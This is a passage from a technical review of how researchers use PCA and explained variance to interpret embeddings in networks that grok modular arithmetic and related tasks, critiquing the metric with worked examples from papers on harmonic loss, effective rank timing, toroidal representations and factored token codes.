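The relations do not have to be in the embedding table. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj and AlQuabeh (2025) found that simple networks with no embedding layer can generalise on modular arithmetic immediately, and that adding the layer delays generalisation. Without the layer, these networks have to represent the relations in their other weights. However, *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that freezing the embedding layer at its random initial values suppressed grokking, which suggests that that paper's network needed trained embeddings to generalise.

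### Looking for the final circle at the start

PCA normally computes new axes for each checkpoint, a saved state of the network during training. In *Some thoughts on Grokking*, Kitouni, a co-author of the 2022 paper, instead fixed the axes to the first two components at the end of training. Projecting all the earlier embeddings onto these axes produced an animation of that paper's transformer. The circle is visible very early, with only neighbouring numbers out of order, and it is clearer in wider models. Kitouni suggests that the network selects a good arrangement that exists by chance at initialisation and then removes the noise around it.

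The axes taken from the final embeddings come close to placing the initial embeddings on a circle in counting order. This is informative because of where the axes come from, since some plane that gives a perfect circle always exists. Fifty-three random vectors in 256 dimensions are linearly independent, so a linear map can send them to any 53 positions in a plane.

The effect appears in a simple model where training only amplifies one frequency, along the directions in which the random initial embeddings already contain a trace of it. These directions become the final axes. Projecting the initial embeddings onto them gives an average circularity of about 0.84, where 1 is a pure wave, and about 0.91 if the embeddings have 512 dimensions. This agrees with Kitouni's observation about wider models. If training had built the circle in directions unrelated to the initial embeddings, the same projection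 would score about 0.04.

The animation is good evidence that training amplifies directions present at the start. It is weak evidence that the initial embeddings were special, because the same calculation works for each of the 26 frequencies. It also cannot show that the network was already using the circle. The plot could only be drawn after training, because its axes come from the end of the run.

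Liu and colleagues also tested how the final axes affect accuracy. They projected the embeddings from earlier steps onto a few principal components of the final embeddings and ran the network on the result. The network was more accurate than when they kept the components with the most variance at that earlier step. The directions that matter for the task do not yet have the most variance, so a standard PCA plot of an early checkpoint shows the wrong directions.

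### Compression after the transition

Plots at 1,000 and 20,000 steps do not show when the circle formed between those steps. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the timing on addition and multiplication modulo 59, mainly with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain stacks of fully connected layers). The embeddings had 128 dimensions and training ran for 200,000 steps. Truong dated the transition to the step when held-out accuracy reached 0.9, and tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which has the same formula as effective dimension.

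In most of these runs Truong held the total size of the weights at a fixed level, the *norm budget*, which changes how quickly a network generalises. Other runs used ordinary weight decay. All the values in this table are approximate:

| MLP runs | Effective rank at the transition | Effective rank at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, norm budget 1.05 | 48 | 12 |
| Addition, slowest to generalise | 10 | 4 |
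| Addition, norm budget 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| Addition, weight decay | 37 | 18 |
| Multiplication, weight decay | 35 | 18 |

With a fixed norm budget, the value at the transition was typically 3 to 5 times the final value. The compression took a median of 18,000 more steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise.

When networks with a norm budget of 1.05 reached 90% accuracy on held-out sums, their embeddings had an effective rank of 48, about as spread out as a random matrix of the same size, which has an effective rank of about 47. At a rank of 48, the first two components can explain at most 20% of the variance, so a researcher who applied PCA at that moment would probably have diagnosed memorisation. The embeddings of networks with a budget of 1.00 looked almost the same at the transition but never compressed, even though held-out accuracy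 levelled off near 99%. Truong excludes these networks from the timing results because they never generalised completely.

The effect was smaller in transformers. The effective rank of their embeddings at the transition was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value, and the compression took a median of about 27,000 further steps. These runs were erratic, and only 16 of the 21 with a fixed norm budget reached a held-out accuracy of 0.9.

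Truong traced part of the difference between networks to layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the activations at each position. A transformer without it had completed 87% of its compression by the transition. Adding layer normalisation alone reduced this to 25%, while the figure for the MLP was 66%. These figures come from few runs, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their sizes. The reason for the effect remains unknown. Truong suspected that insensitivity to the scale of the inputs was responsible and set the criteria for a test in advance, but a network with only that property had completed 90% of its compression by the transition.

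Liu and colleagues had described the circle as appearing quickly at the time of generalisation. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues plotted effective dimension on a logarithmic time axis, where a delay from step 18,000 to step 36,000 looks short, and they trained a transformer, where the overstatement is mild. The practical consequence for anyone using PCA is to keep training until the components stop changing. That point can be hard to identify, because some of Truong's MLPs with weak weight decay stayed at an effective rank of about 22 long after generalising and then fell to about 4.

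The timing also depends on what researchers measure. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) found in *Topological Signatures of Grokking* that a loop in the embeddings becomes prominent as the network generalises. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author as the audit, instead measured the activations just before the output. In all ten runs, the variance of these activations became concentrated in fewer directions about 1,020 steps before generalisation. The same concentration occurred in MLPs that never generalised, so it does not show that a network has learned a rule either.

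### Structure before the transition

Embeddings can look random after a network has generalised, and they may also contain useful structure before it does. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) looked for such structure in MLPs with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97. These networks have no separate embedding layer, but the 256 weights from each input number to the hidden neurons serve as its embedding.

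In a network that has generalised, most neurons have weights that rise and fall periodically as the input number increases, roughly following a square wave, which switches between two levels. Each of these neurons has one frequency and three phases, one for each input and one for the output. The output phase is the sum of the two input phases, which is the rule for adding angles on a circle, spread over many neurons.

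Swaroop then examined each network at the step where it first reached 99% training accuracy. For every neuron, Swaroop extracted the strongest frequency and the three phases, then replaced the actual weights with ideal waves of that frequency and those phases. The original networks answered 0% of the held-out sums correctly, while the rebuilt ones averaged 85%. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1 in 97, which is chance, so the ideal waves alone do not explain the improvement.

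The gap was even larger when Swaroop gave 30% of the training sums wrong answers. At the end of training, these networks had a held-out accuracy of 0.40%, while their rebuilt versions reached 95.8%.

By the time they finished memorising, the networks had clearly learned more than a list of answers. However, the reconstruction makes substantial corrections, giving every neuron a clean wave of the same strength and removing the biases. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases from the early checkpoints, the rebuilt networks scored only 37% to 63%, depending on the share of wrong labels. The networks had learned the frequencies and phases but could not yet use them properly. The finding covers one task and one type of network, and the reconstruction fails with the tanh activation function.

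PCA would probably not detect this structure, because the neurons' frequencies are spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48, even in the networks that have generalised. The first two components would therefore hold only a few per cent of the variance, about as much as they would for random vectors.

Structure that appears early does not necessarily cause the later generalisation. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, tested a related claim by measuring how many of a transformer's hidden units share the same dominant frequency. The measured structure depends heavily on the order in which the researcher lists the answers. In multiplication modulo 5, repeatedly multiplying by 2 runs through 1, 2, 4, 3 and back to 1. Multiplication therefore acts as a rotation when the numbers are in that order, but looks irregular in counting order.

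Sivasankar trained 60 networks on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. In 59 of them, the measure reached a lasting high level sooner with the answers in the order of powers than in counting order or random order. For moduli 59 and 97, this usually happened before the network generalised. Untrained networks already score higher in the order of powers, but when Sivasankar required an equal rise from each starting level, that order still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for each modulus.

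However, memorisation also came before generalisation in all 179 of Sivasankar's runs that generalised, including those on other tasks, and by a wider margin on average. A signal can therefore precede generalisation without having anything to do with the rule. The time at which the units came to share a frequency was also only weakly correlated with the time of generalisation (rank correlation 0.18). Sivasankar withdrew an earlier version of the paper that had called this synchronisation a causal precursor. Swaroop's networks with wrong labels are another reason for caution, because they contained most of the solution but never generalised.

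### Symmetry first, geometry later

Hwang and Park propose that a network first memorises its training examples, then generalises when it learns the symmetries of the task, and only afterwards arranges its embeddings in a compact shape. This order would explain why structure appears early and compression late.

A symmetry here is a rule that connects the answers to different questions. For addition, 3 + 7 must equal 7 + 3, and (a + b) + c must equal a + (b + c). For shortest distances in a graph, if node b lies on a shortest path from a to c, the distances from a to b and from b to c must sum to the distance from a to c. Hwang and Park measured how far a network's predictions violate such rules. Across 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect held-out accuracy once the violations fell below a level that was typical for each task, although the boundary was not completely sharp.

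The experiments applied PCA to embeddings from six modular operations, six kinds of graph and two comparison tasks. In modular addition, the first two components form an approximate circle and later pairs form further circles, which together make a closed helix. For multiplication, the theory predicts a circle with the numbers arranged by powers rather than in counting order, so the labels would look scrambled even on a perfect circle. The graph tasks included a 7 × 7 lattice, a cycle and a path of 64 nodes each, and a hypercube of 128 nodes, and the embeddings took shapes that reflected these graphs. In most cases, the shape became visible only after the number of components that each explained more than 1% of the variance had fallen far enough.

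Hwang and Park added penalties to the training objective to test whether symmetry matters more than compactness. Penalising violations of the symmetries made the networks generalise earlier on all the tasks. Penalties that favour embeddings with few dimensions also helped, but less. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a penalty for treating 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 differently gives the network information about the correct answers, while a penalty on dimensions does not.

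In another experiment, an MLP trained on 80% of the addition table generalised perfectly without weight decay. Hwang and Park conclude that weight decay mainly makes the embeddings more orderly once the network has learned the rule. But removing weight decay prevented generalisation in Ding and colleagues' networks, so its role seems to depend on the set-up.

Hwang and Park's results are also in some tension with Truong's measurements. Their transformers had no layer normalisation, and Truong found that without it, most of the compression was complete by the transition. Hwang and Park judged the shapes largely by eye and counted components above 1%, whereas Truong used effective rank. Neither study applied both measures to the same runs.

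## Explained variance as a score for comparing networks

Researchers also use explained variance to compare finished networks trained with different methods, and they favour the method whose embeddings score higher. Baek and colleagues use it to compare the usual cross-entropy loss (the quantity that training minimises) with *harmonic loss*, which they propose as a replacement. They treat high explained variance as one of two signs that a network is easy to interpret.

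### A loss based on distance

Both losses start from the vector x that the network computes just before its output, and from one weight vector wᵢ for each possible answer. Under cross-entropy, answer i has the score wᵢ · x, and its probability is exp(wᵢ · x) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all answers. Under harmonic loss, the network measures the distance dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖ to each weight vector, and the probability is

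pᵢ = (1/dᵢ^β) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼ^β),

where the exponent β sets how quickly probability falls with distance. With β = 1 and distances of 1, 2 and 4, the three answers have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In both cases the loss is −log p for the correct answer.

Once a cross-entropy network answers every training case correctly, doubling all its weight vectors doubles the scores and makes it more confident. Scores of 2 and 1 give the better answer a probability of 0.73, while 4 and 2 give it 0.88. The loss therefore keeps falling as the weights grow, and no finite weights minimise it. Under harmonic loss, doubling x and all the weight vectors doubles every distance but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The loss reaches zero when x coincides with the correct weight vector, which can happen at any size. Baek and colleagues show that each weight vector then lies close to a weighted average of the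 x vectors for its answer, so it acts as the centre of a class.

They also suggest that cross-entropy does not reward a network for removing irrelevant variation. If x moves a distance h at right angles to the space that contains all the weight vectors, its inner products with them stay the same, so cross-entropy does not change. But if x started inside that space, the move adds h² to every squared distance between x and a weight vector, which makes the distances more alike. With two answers at distances of 0.1 and 1, and β = 1, the nearer one has a probability of 0.91. After a move of h = 0.5, the distances are 0.51 and 1.12 and the probability drops to 0.69, so harmonic loss penalises the move.

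This argument is about x, but the PCA plots show the input embeddings, which come two hidden layers before x in Baek and colleagues' MLPs. Those layers could ignore surplus variation in the embeddings, so its effect on x has to be measured.

### Five tasks

Baek and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with each loss, starting from 20 different random seeds. All the embeddings had 16 dimensions, and all the networks had the same weight decay, plus a separate penalty on the size of the embeddings. There were five tasks:

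- **Lattice:** given three points of a 5 × 5 lattice, name the fourth point that completes a parallelogram.
- **Modular addition:** add two numbers modulo 31.
- **Equivalence classes:** decide whether two numbers below 40 leave the same remainder when divided by 5.
- **Family tree:** name the parent, grandparent or sibling of a node in a binary tree with 127 nodes.
- **Permutations:** combine two of the 24 permutations of four objects.

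The next table gives the median explained variance for the MLPs, with the range in brackets, and the baseline for random vectors of the same size.

| Task | Random baseline | Cross-entropy | Harmonic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 32% | 90% (89–92%) | 100% (all runs) |
| Modular addition | 30% | 46% (35–63%) | 100% (51–100%) |
| Equivalence classes | 28% | 97% (86–98%) | 81% (64–92%) |
| Family tree | 20% | 29% (27–32%) | 51% (41–60%) |
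| Permutations | 33% | 39% (32–46%) | 38% (27–86%) |

The cross-entropy values for the lattice come from ten runs and all the others from twenty.

Harmonic loss has a clear advantage on the lattice, modular addition and the family tree. Baek and colleagues could recognise the tree only in the plots of harmonic MLPs. For modular addition, the printed values show that fourteen of the twenty harmonic MLPs scored 100% and the other six scored between 51% and 61%, although the paper says that almost all runs found a perfect circle. Two circles of similar strength would score slightly above 50%, so these six networks probably learned two frequencies. If so, their lower scores come from having a second circle and are not evidence that they add less well.

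The advantage on modular addition is also much smaller in transformers. Their median was 61% with cross-entropy and 64% with harmonic loss. The harmonic runs ranged from 30%, which equals the random baseline, to 96%.

The ranking of the MLPs is reversed on equivalence classes, but Baek and colleagues still prefer the harmonic plots, because the clusters in the cross-entropy plots look stretched. The score is a poor measure of grouping here. Suppose the grouping is perfect, with all eight numbers in each class sharing one embedding. Two components then explain 50% of the variance if the five classes are equally far apart, because the variance is spread evenly over four dimensions, but 100% if the classes lie on a ring.

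Explained variance can also be low for permutation embeddings with clear structure. Baek and colleagues describe harmonic MLPs in which the embeddings several times formed six clean clusters of four permutations, matching a real subdivision of the group. Six equally distant clusters would span five dimensions and score only 40%, not far above the random baseline of 33%.

### Networks that learn the same rule and score differently

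For modular addition, Baek and colleagues also show three individual MLPs:

| Loss | Weight decay | Generalises? | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 | No | 26% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | Yes, after a long delay | 58% |
| Harmonic | 0 | Yes, quickly | 100% |

The network that failed to generalise scored about as much as random vectors would, as the test predicts. The other two networks both answer held-out sums correctly and have a circle in their first two components, but their scores are 42 points apart. The score would be misleading as a measure of how fully a network has learned addition, because it would place the cross-entropy network little more than halfway there.

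The missing 42% could belong to a second circle or be spread evenly over the remaining dimensions. Adding components would distinguish the two cases, because two circles reach 100% at the fourth component, while evenly spread variation reaches it only at the sixteenth. Baek and colleagues plot cumulative explained variance for the five tasks, and these curves contain more information than the single number above each plot.

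A plot with no visible circle is also inconclusive. McCracken and colleagues repeated Zhong and colleagues' experiments, applied a Fourier transform to the principal components, and found that the non-circular plots combined two components with different frequencies. A cross-entropy network that seems to lack a circle may therefore have several circles.

### The 2026 follow-up

In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) replaced the Euclidean distance in harmonic loss with alternatives such as cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. On modular addition, networks trained with cross-entropy had an explained variance of about 20–30% and irregular plots. With harmonic loss using Euclidean distance, the explained variance was close to 100% and the embeddings formed a circle. Many of the other distances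 gave much the same result. They call this combination a "quantitative and visual certificate of representation clarity".

The account of this experiment gives neither the modulus nor the embedding dimension, so there is no definite baseline for the 20–30%. If it used 31 numbers and 16 dimensions, like Baek and colleagues' closely similar experiment, the baseline is 30%, and the cross-entropy embeddings were no more concentrated than random vectors. For a much larger matrix, the same values would be strong evidence of structure.

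Whichever size is right, the low score is compatible with generalisation. Miller-Golub and colleagues report that these networks' held-out accuracy improved after the long delay typical of grokking. A perfectly regular solution with four or five equally strong circles would also score in this range. But Baek and colleagues' network, which scored 26%, in the same range, had failed to generalise.

Miller-Golub and colleagues apply the score to image classifiers as well, using the vectors x just before the output. Here it often moves independently of accuracy. The examples below come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories:

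| Network and data | Change from cross-entropy to | Explained variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Euclidean distance | 10% → 84% | 40% → 29% |
| MLP, CIFAR-100 | Bray–Curtis distance | 29% → 98% | 26% → 23% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Cosine distance | 26% → 76% | 84% → 93% |

The vision transformer lost more than a quarter of its accuracy while its features became far more compact. One plausible reason is that 100 categories are hard to separate in a plane, but the experiments do not test this. In the ResNet-50, a convolutional network, both accuracy and compactness rose.

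For language models, the paper treats high explained variance in the first five components as a gain in interpretability. It treats high effective rank as a gain in performance, since a low rank can mean that the representations have collapsed. Effective rank here has the same formula as effective dimension, so it generally falls as variance becomes concentrated. A method that improves one score will usually worsen the other, and it is not obvious which one a researcher should prioritise.

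### How regularisation changes the score

Explained variance measures how compact the embeddings are. Embeddings can become more compact while the network's rule stays the same, because weight penalties also shrink coordinates that the later layers ignore.

Suppose a network places 31 numbers on a circle with a total variance of 1. In its other 14 dimensions the embeddings have arbitrary values, also with a total variance of 1 and spread evenly, and the later layers ignore these dimensions. The circle then holds 50% of the variance. Halving the arbitrary values divides their variance by four, which raises the score to 1/1.25, or 80%. At a tenth of their original size, the score is 99%. Neither change alters the network's answer to any sum. Weight decay shrinks the arbitrary values in this way, and nothing opposes it because they have no effect on the loss.

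Two networks with the same rule can score differently because one had stronger weight decay or trained for longer. Using the same weight decay for both does not fully solve this, because its effect may depend on the loss. Cross-entropy pushes the output weights to grow, while weight decay shrinks them. Harmonic loss does not depend on the overall scale of x and the weight vectors, so it does not counteract this shrinkage.

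Baek and colleagues' case study shows that harmonic loss can produce a clean circle without weight decay, so the loss itself matters. They do not state whether the separate penalty on the embeddings remained in place for that run. To find which part of the loss is responsible, they tested two hybrids, one combining distances with the usual exponentials and the other combining inner products with inverse powers. Either change was enough to recover the lattice. On modular addition, each improved the circle, but explained variance stayed well below 100% unless the network had both. That fits the argument about scale, because a network that uses distances with exponentials can still become more confident by enlarging all its vectors.

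Accuracy on held-out cases, which can be measured without plotting the embeddings, is better evidence that harmonic loss helps networks learn rules. Baek and colleagues found that harmonic networks needed a similar amount of training data or much less, and that the delay between fitting the training set and generalising was shorter overall.

### Parallelograms in GPT-2

Baek and colleagues' other sign of interpretability does take account of the labels. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with about 128 million parameters, once with cross-entropy loss and once with harmonic loss. After 10,000 steps the two versions predicted text about equally well, with validation losses of 3.159 and 3.146 respectively.

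They then took pairs of words with a shared relation, such as *jump* and *jumped*, or *fasten* and *fastened*, and projected their embeddings onto the first two principal components. If the step from present to past is the same for both verbs, the four points form a parallelogram. The *parallelogram loss* measures the departure from this:

‖E(jump) + E(fastened) − E(jumped) − E(fasten)‖ / σ,

where σ is the root-mean-square length of the projected embeddings. A perfect parallelogram scores 0, and four unrelated points would typically score about 2. The harmonic model had lower losses on all twelve relations that Baek and colleagues tried.

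The loss can also be low because the two components do not capture the relation. If *jump* and *jumped* land on the same point, and so do *fasten* and *fastened*, the loss is zero but the components contain no information about tense. The example plots suggest that this is more of a problem for cross-entropy, whose parallelograms were flat, while the harmonic ones were closer to rectangles. In the sixth layer, however, the harmonic model tended to put the lower-case and upper-case forms of a word in the same place, while the cross-entropy model kept them apart.

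The test also covers only two of the 768 dimensions, and the harmonic model's peak learning rate was ten times higher, so the models differed in more than their loss function. Baek and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal vectors to measure how much usable information they held. On judging a sentence's sentiment, the classifiers scored 77.9 with the harmonic model and 76.2 with the cross-entropy model at the lowest layer, and 79.9 with both at the sixth. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, they scored 74.3 with the harmonic model and 73.9 with the cross-entropy model at the lowest layer, and 77.1 and 78.2 at the sixth. The reported uncertainties are about as large as these differences or larger, so the tidier parallelograms brought no clear gain on either task.

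## Networks that generalise although explained variance is low

Baek and colleagues' cross-entropy network answered held-out sums correctly even though its explained variance was only 58%. Other networks that generalise have much lower explained variance, and detailed studies of a few of them show why. Some need several directions of similar strength for one rule, and others encode many attributes at once. In some, the structure forms only in a later layer, so a plot of the embeddings cannot show it. PCA can also hide a regular shape by combining directions that belong to different parts of a rule.

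### A torus with four equal components

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared four types of network that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Each network has a single table of 128-dimensional embeddings, but the four types combine the embeddings of a and b differently. One MLP receives their sum, and another receives them concatenated into a vector of 256 numbers. The other two types are transformers, one with fixed, uniform attention and one with learned attention.

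Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied PCA to the first hidden layer, not the embedding table. They grouped the neurons by frequency and analysed each group separately. Each row of a group's matrix is a pair (a, b), which gives 59² = 3,481 rows, and each column holds one neuron's *pre-activations*, the values it computes before its nonlinear step. For the MLP with summed embeddings and for both transformers, two components explained more than 99% of a group's variance. For the MLP with side-by-side embeddings, the first four components explained about 25% each.

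The difference comes from the neurons' phases. A neuron with frequency k computes approximately cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ), where θₐ = 2πka/59 and the phases φ and ψ are fixed for that neuron. Expanding the cosines gives

cos φ cos θₐ − sin φ sin θₐ + cos ψ cos θ_b − sin ψ sin θ_b.

If φ = ψ in every neuron, this simplifies to

cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θ_b).

All the neurons in the group are then combinations of the same two quantities, so two components are enough, and the pairs fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the group needs all four of cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. Over all pairs, these have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so if the phases are also evenly spread, PCA finds four components with equal variance. The first two quantities place a on one circle and the last two place b on another, so the pairs lie on a torus (the surface of a ring)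 in four dimensions.

A researcher who looked only at the first two components of the torus would see half the variance, in a plane that PCA had chosen almost arbitrarily. If that were the plane of a's circle, each of the 59 visible points would hold 59 pairs, one for every possible sum. Colouring the points by the correct answer would then reveal no pattern, and the layer would seem to contain no information about the sum. The researcher could find reason to doubt this conclusion by comparing the result with a random baseline, because two components of a random matrix with 3,481 rows and 200 columns explain only about 1.5% of the variance.

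Looking at all four components explains this case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues confirmed the shapes with persistent homology, a method that counts the loops and enclosed hollows in a cloud of points. A disc has neither, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow. The team trained 100 networks of each type at each of three depths. The first layer usually formed a torus in the MLP with side-by-side embeddings and a disc in the other networks.

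The torus has lower explained variance than the disc, but it has the advantage that every pair is equally far from the centre. On the disc, a pair's position is the sum of two points on a circle, so its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. With frequency 1, the points for 0 and 30 are almost opposite, and their sum has a length of 0.05, compared with 2 for 0 + 0. The neurons in that group therefore respond very weakly to 0 + 30. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the torus network as more efficient because it can go directly from the torus to a circle of answers after one nonlinear step.

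Explained variance also depends on whether the neurons are grouped before PCA. If a layer contained four equally strong frequencies and the PCA covered all its neurons together, the torus network would have sixteen equal components, and the first two would explain 12.5% of the variance.

### Components with different frequencies

Embedding tables with several circles raise a related problem. The two components of an ideal circle have equal variance, but in a trained network they usually differ a little. If another circle has similar strength, sorting the components by variance can separate the two halves of the first circle. For example, a table with frequencies 1 and 2 might have these components:

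| Component | Wave | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequency 1, cosine | 27% |
| 2 | Frequency 2, cosine | 26% |
| 3 | Frequency 2, sine | 24% |
| 4 | Frequency 1, sine | 23% |

The standard plot shows component 1 against component 2. As the input number increases, the points move from side to side at one frequency and up and down at another, tracing a *Lissajous figure*. Here the figure is part of a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1. With 59 inputs, 3 and 56 land on the same point, as do 4 and 55, so the network would appear unable to tell the inputs in each pair apart. A shift in one wave's phase changes the parabola into a figure of eight. At less simple frequency ratios, the curve crosses itself so often that 59 points on it can look like random scatter.

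Both circles are still present, one in components 1 and 4 and the other in components 2 and 3. A Fourier transform of each component identifies these pairs. It takes the inputs' positions along the component, with the inputs in numerical order, and measures how strongly each frequency contributes. A pure wave gives a single peak, and components that peak at the same frequency belong to the same circle.

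McCracken and colleagues attributed Zhong and colleagues' non-circular plots to pairs of components with different frequencies. One of their example networks had the frequencies 8, 25, 35 and 42. Two of its components, plotted against each other, formed a circle if they shared a frequency and a Lissajous figure if they did not. A researcher who looked only at the first two components could have concluded that such a network used some other method of addition, or none.

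When PCA mixes two circles of equal variance, each component has two peaks and the pairing fails. Ding and colleagues' projection onto each frequency still works.

Even a pair of components that shows a clear pattern can contain only part of the rule. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, Salah and Yevick (2024) trained MLPs without an embedding layer and applied PCA to the weights of the last layer, where each possible answer has its own row. For addition modulo 20, the first and second pairs of components each showed five clusters of four numbers, and the third pair showed four clusters of five.

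Circles produce these clusters when the frequency and the modulus share a factor. Frequency 4 moves each number 72° further than the last, so it returns to the start after five steps, and the numbers 3, 8, 13 and 18 coincide. The position on this circle gives only the remainder after division by 5. Frequency 5 has four positions and gives the remainder after division by 4. The first plot alone shows only five groups of answers, but the third pair adds the information needed to distinguish the numbers within each group. For example, 13 is the only number below 20 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 1 when divided by 4.

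Salah and Yevick saw these patterns only some time after the networks had generalised, which fits Truong's finding that embeddings become compact after the transition. To see the patterns, a researcher therefore needs to examine the later principal components at a late checkpoint.

### Bit patterns in a table of 256 numbers

Modular addition has one relation to encode, but in other tasks each input has many relevant attributes. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) studied networks that predict the output of pseudorandom number generators, which use fixed rules to produce numbers that look random. Each generator keeps a hidden number s, called the state. At each step it replaces s with (a·s + c) mod m, then scrambles the bits of the new state to produce an output. In the variant whose embeddings they examined most closely, the state has 16 bits and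 the output has 8. The last scrambling step rotates the output, so that bits pushed out at one end return at the other. For example, rotating 00010111 (23) right by one place gives 10001011 (139).

The transformer reads a series of outputs and predicts the next one. Its training data came from 1,024 values of the multiplier a combined with 1,024 values of the increment c. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on generators with other multipliers and increments after seeing 128 outputs. Memorising the training sequences could not achieve this, because each new generator produces different sequences.

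The embedding table has 256 rows and 1,024 columns. Its first four components explain 5.1%, 4.0%, 3.2% and 2.4% of the variance. The first two together explain 9.1%, more than five times the 1.7% baseline that Ma's correction gives for random vectors of this size. All four explain about 15%, more than four times their baseline of at most 3.5%. Without this comparison, the low totals would look like those of a lookup table.

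The components also have clear meanings:

- The first follows the number of zeros in the token's binary form.
- The second follows the number of separate runs of zeros, where a run may continue from the end of the token to its beginning.
- The third follows the difference between the number of ones in even positions and the number in odd positions.
- The fourth follows, approximately, a weighted contrast between bit positions.

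Tao and Barkeshli found no simple interpretation for the fifth and sixth.

In the plot of the first two components, the tokens form 18 tight clusters. One cluster includes 23, 46, 51 and 139, which have no obvious relation in decimal. In binary, every token in the cluster has four zeros in two runs. Rotation changes neither count, so the arrangement matches the last step of the generator. This interpretation required comparing the percentages with the baseline for a table of this size and rewriting the labels in binary, which shows the relevant attributes.

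The other 85% of the variance is spread over many directions. Tao and Barkeshli suggest that the network needs these to keep individual tokens distinct. The number and runs of zeros cannot distinguish 23 from 46, but these tokens can lead to different predictions. The table thus appears to have a shared part that encodes bit patterns and a part specific to each token, which resembles a lookup table. Explained variance mostly reflects the token-specific part because that part is larger.

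Further experiments suggest that the shared part is not a coincidence. The same clusters appeared in networks trained on generators with larger moduli. Tao and Barkeshli also initialised a network with the 8-bit network's weights and trained it on 9-bit outputs. The 256 transferred embeddings moved only slightly, while the 256 new ones started at random positions and gradually joined the arrangement. A network trained on several types of generator together, including one without scrambling, grouped its tokens in a more general way. However, these observations of where the embeddings end up do not show how the later layers use the first four components, and Tao and Barkeshli leave a full account of the mechanism to future work.

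### Five hidden factors

The bits of a number are easy to guess as attributes, but nothing about the tokens reveals their attributes in an experiment from *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). Five independent random processes each emit a symbol at every step. Three choose from three symbols and two from four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, each assigned a number from 0 to 431. The transformer sees only these numbers and a start-of-sequence marker, and has to predict the next number.

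In one numbering that Shai and colleagues describe, token 347 stands for the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, and token 239 stands for 2, 1, 2, 0 and 2. The two tokens differ in just one factor, but the network can learn this only from the sequences in which they occur.

After training, the embedding table of 433 rows and 120 columns had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, the number needed to encode each factor separately. If a factor's values are equally distant points, three values form a triangle, which needs two dimensions, and four form a tetrahedron, which needs three. Three triangles and two tetrahedra therefore need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. If all 12 were equally strong, the first two components would explain 17% of the variance, compared with a random baseline of about 4%.

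Shai and colleagues plotted components in consecutive pairs, from 1 and 2 up to 11 and 12, and coloured the points by each factor's symbol in turn. Different pairs separated the symbols of different factors. Embeddings from before training showed no such pattern. Someone who plotted only the first pair would have seen at most a small part of this code, with unrelated-looking token numbers grouped together, and could reasonably have concluded that the network had learned one rough classification and memorised the rest.

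Shai and colleagues could use this colouring because they had designed the factors. In ordinary data, a researcher may not know which attributes to try. But counting the important singular values requires no labels, and finding 12 out of a possible 120 is already strong evidence against a table of unrelated vectors.

For the later layers, Shai and colleagues replaced colouring with an experiment. They kept the symbols of four factors fixed while varying the fifth, then subtracted the mean from the resulting activations and applied PCA. They repeated this for every factor, which gave five sets of directions. The first two directions in each set were nearly perpendicular to those in the other sets. It took 11 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance in all the activations together. Theory predicts 10 if the network tracks the factors separately and 135 if it tracks all their combinations jointly.

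Predictions can even improve as a representation spreads over more dimensions. In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced up to half of the tokens with random ones. Tracking the factors separately then loses some information, because genuine and random tokens cannot be distinguished with certainty. At every noise level, the networks first compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and predicted more accurately. A researcher who took the resulting fall in explained variance as a sign of memorisation would have been wrong.

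### Structure that forms after the embedding table

In the networks of Tao and Barkeshli and of Shai and colleagues, the relations are in the embedding table, even if the first two components capture little of them. A deeper network can instead represent the relations in a later layer. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on functions of the form ax + by mod 29. The network is not given a and b, and has to infer the function from up to 32 examples of x, y and the answer. He and colleagues trained on some of the 29² = 841 functions and tested on others.

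As in Sivasankar's experiments, multiplication acts as a rotation once the numbers are ordered as successive powers of one number, here 27. For instance, 2 is 27¹⁵ and 3 is 27¹⁹. Their product is 27³⁴, which equals 27⁶, or 6, because the powers repeat after 28 steps.

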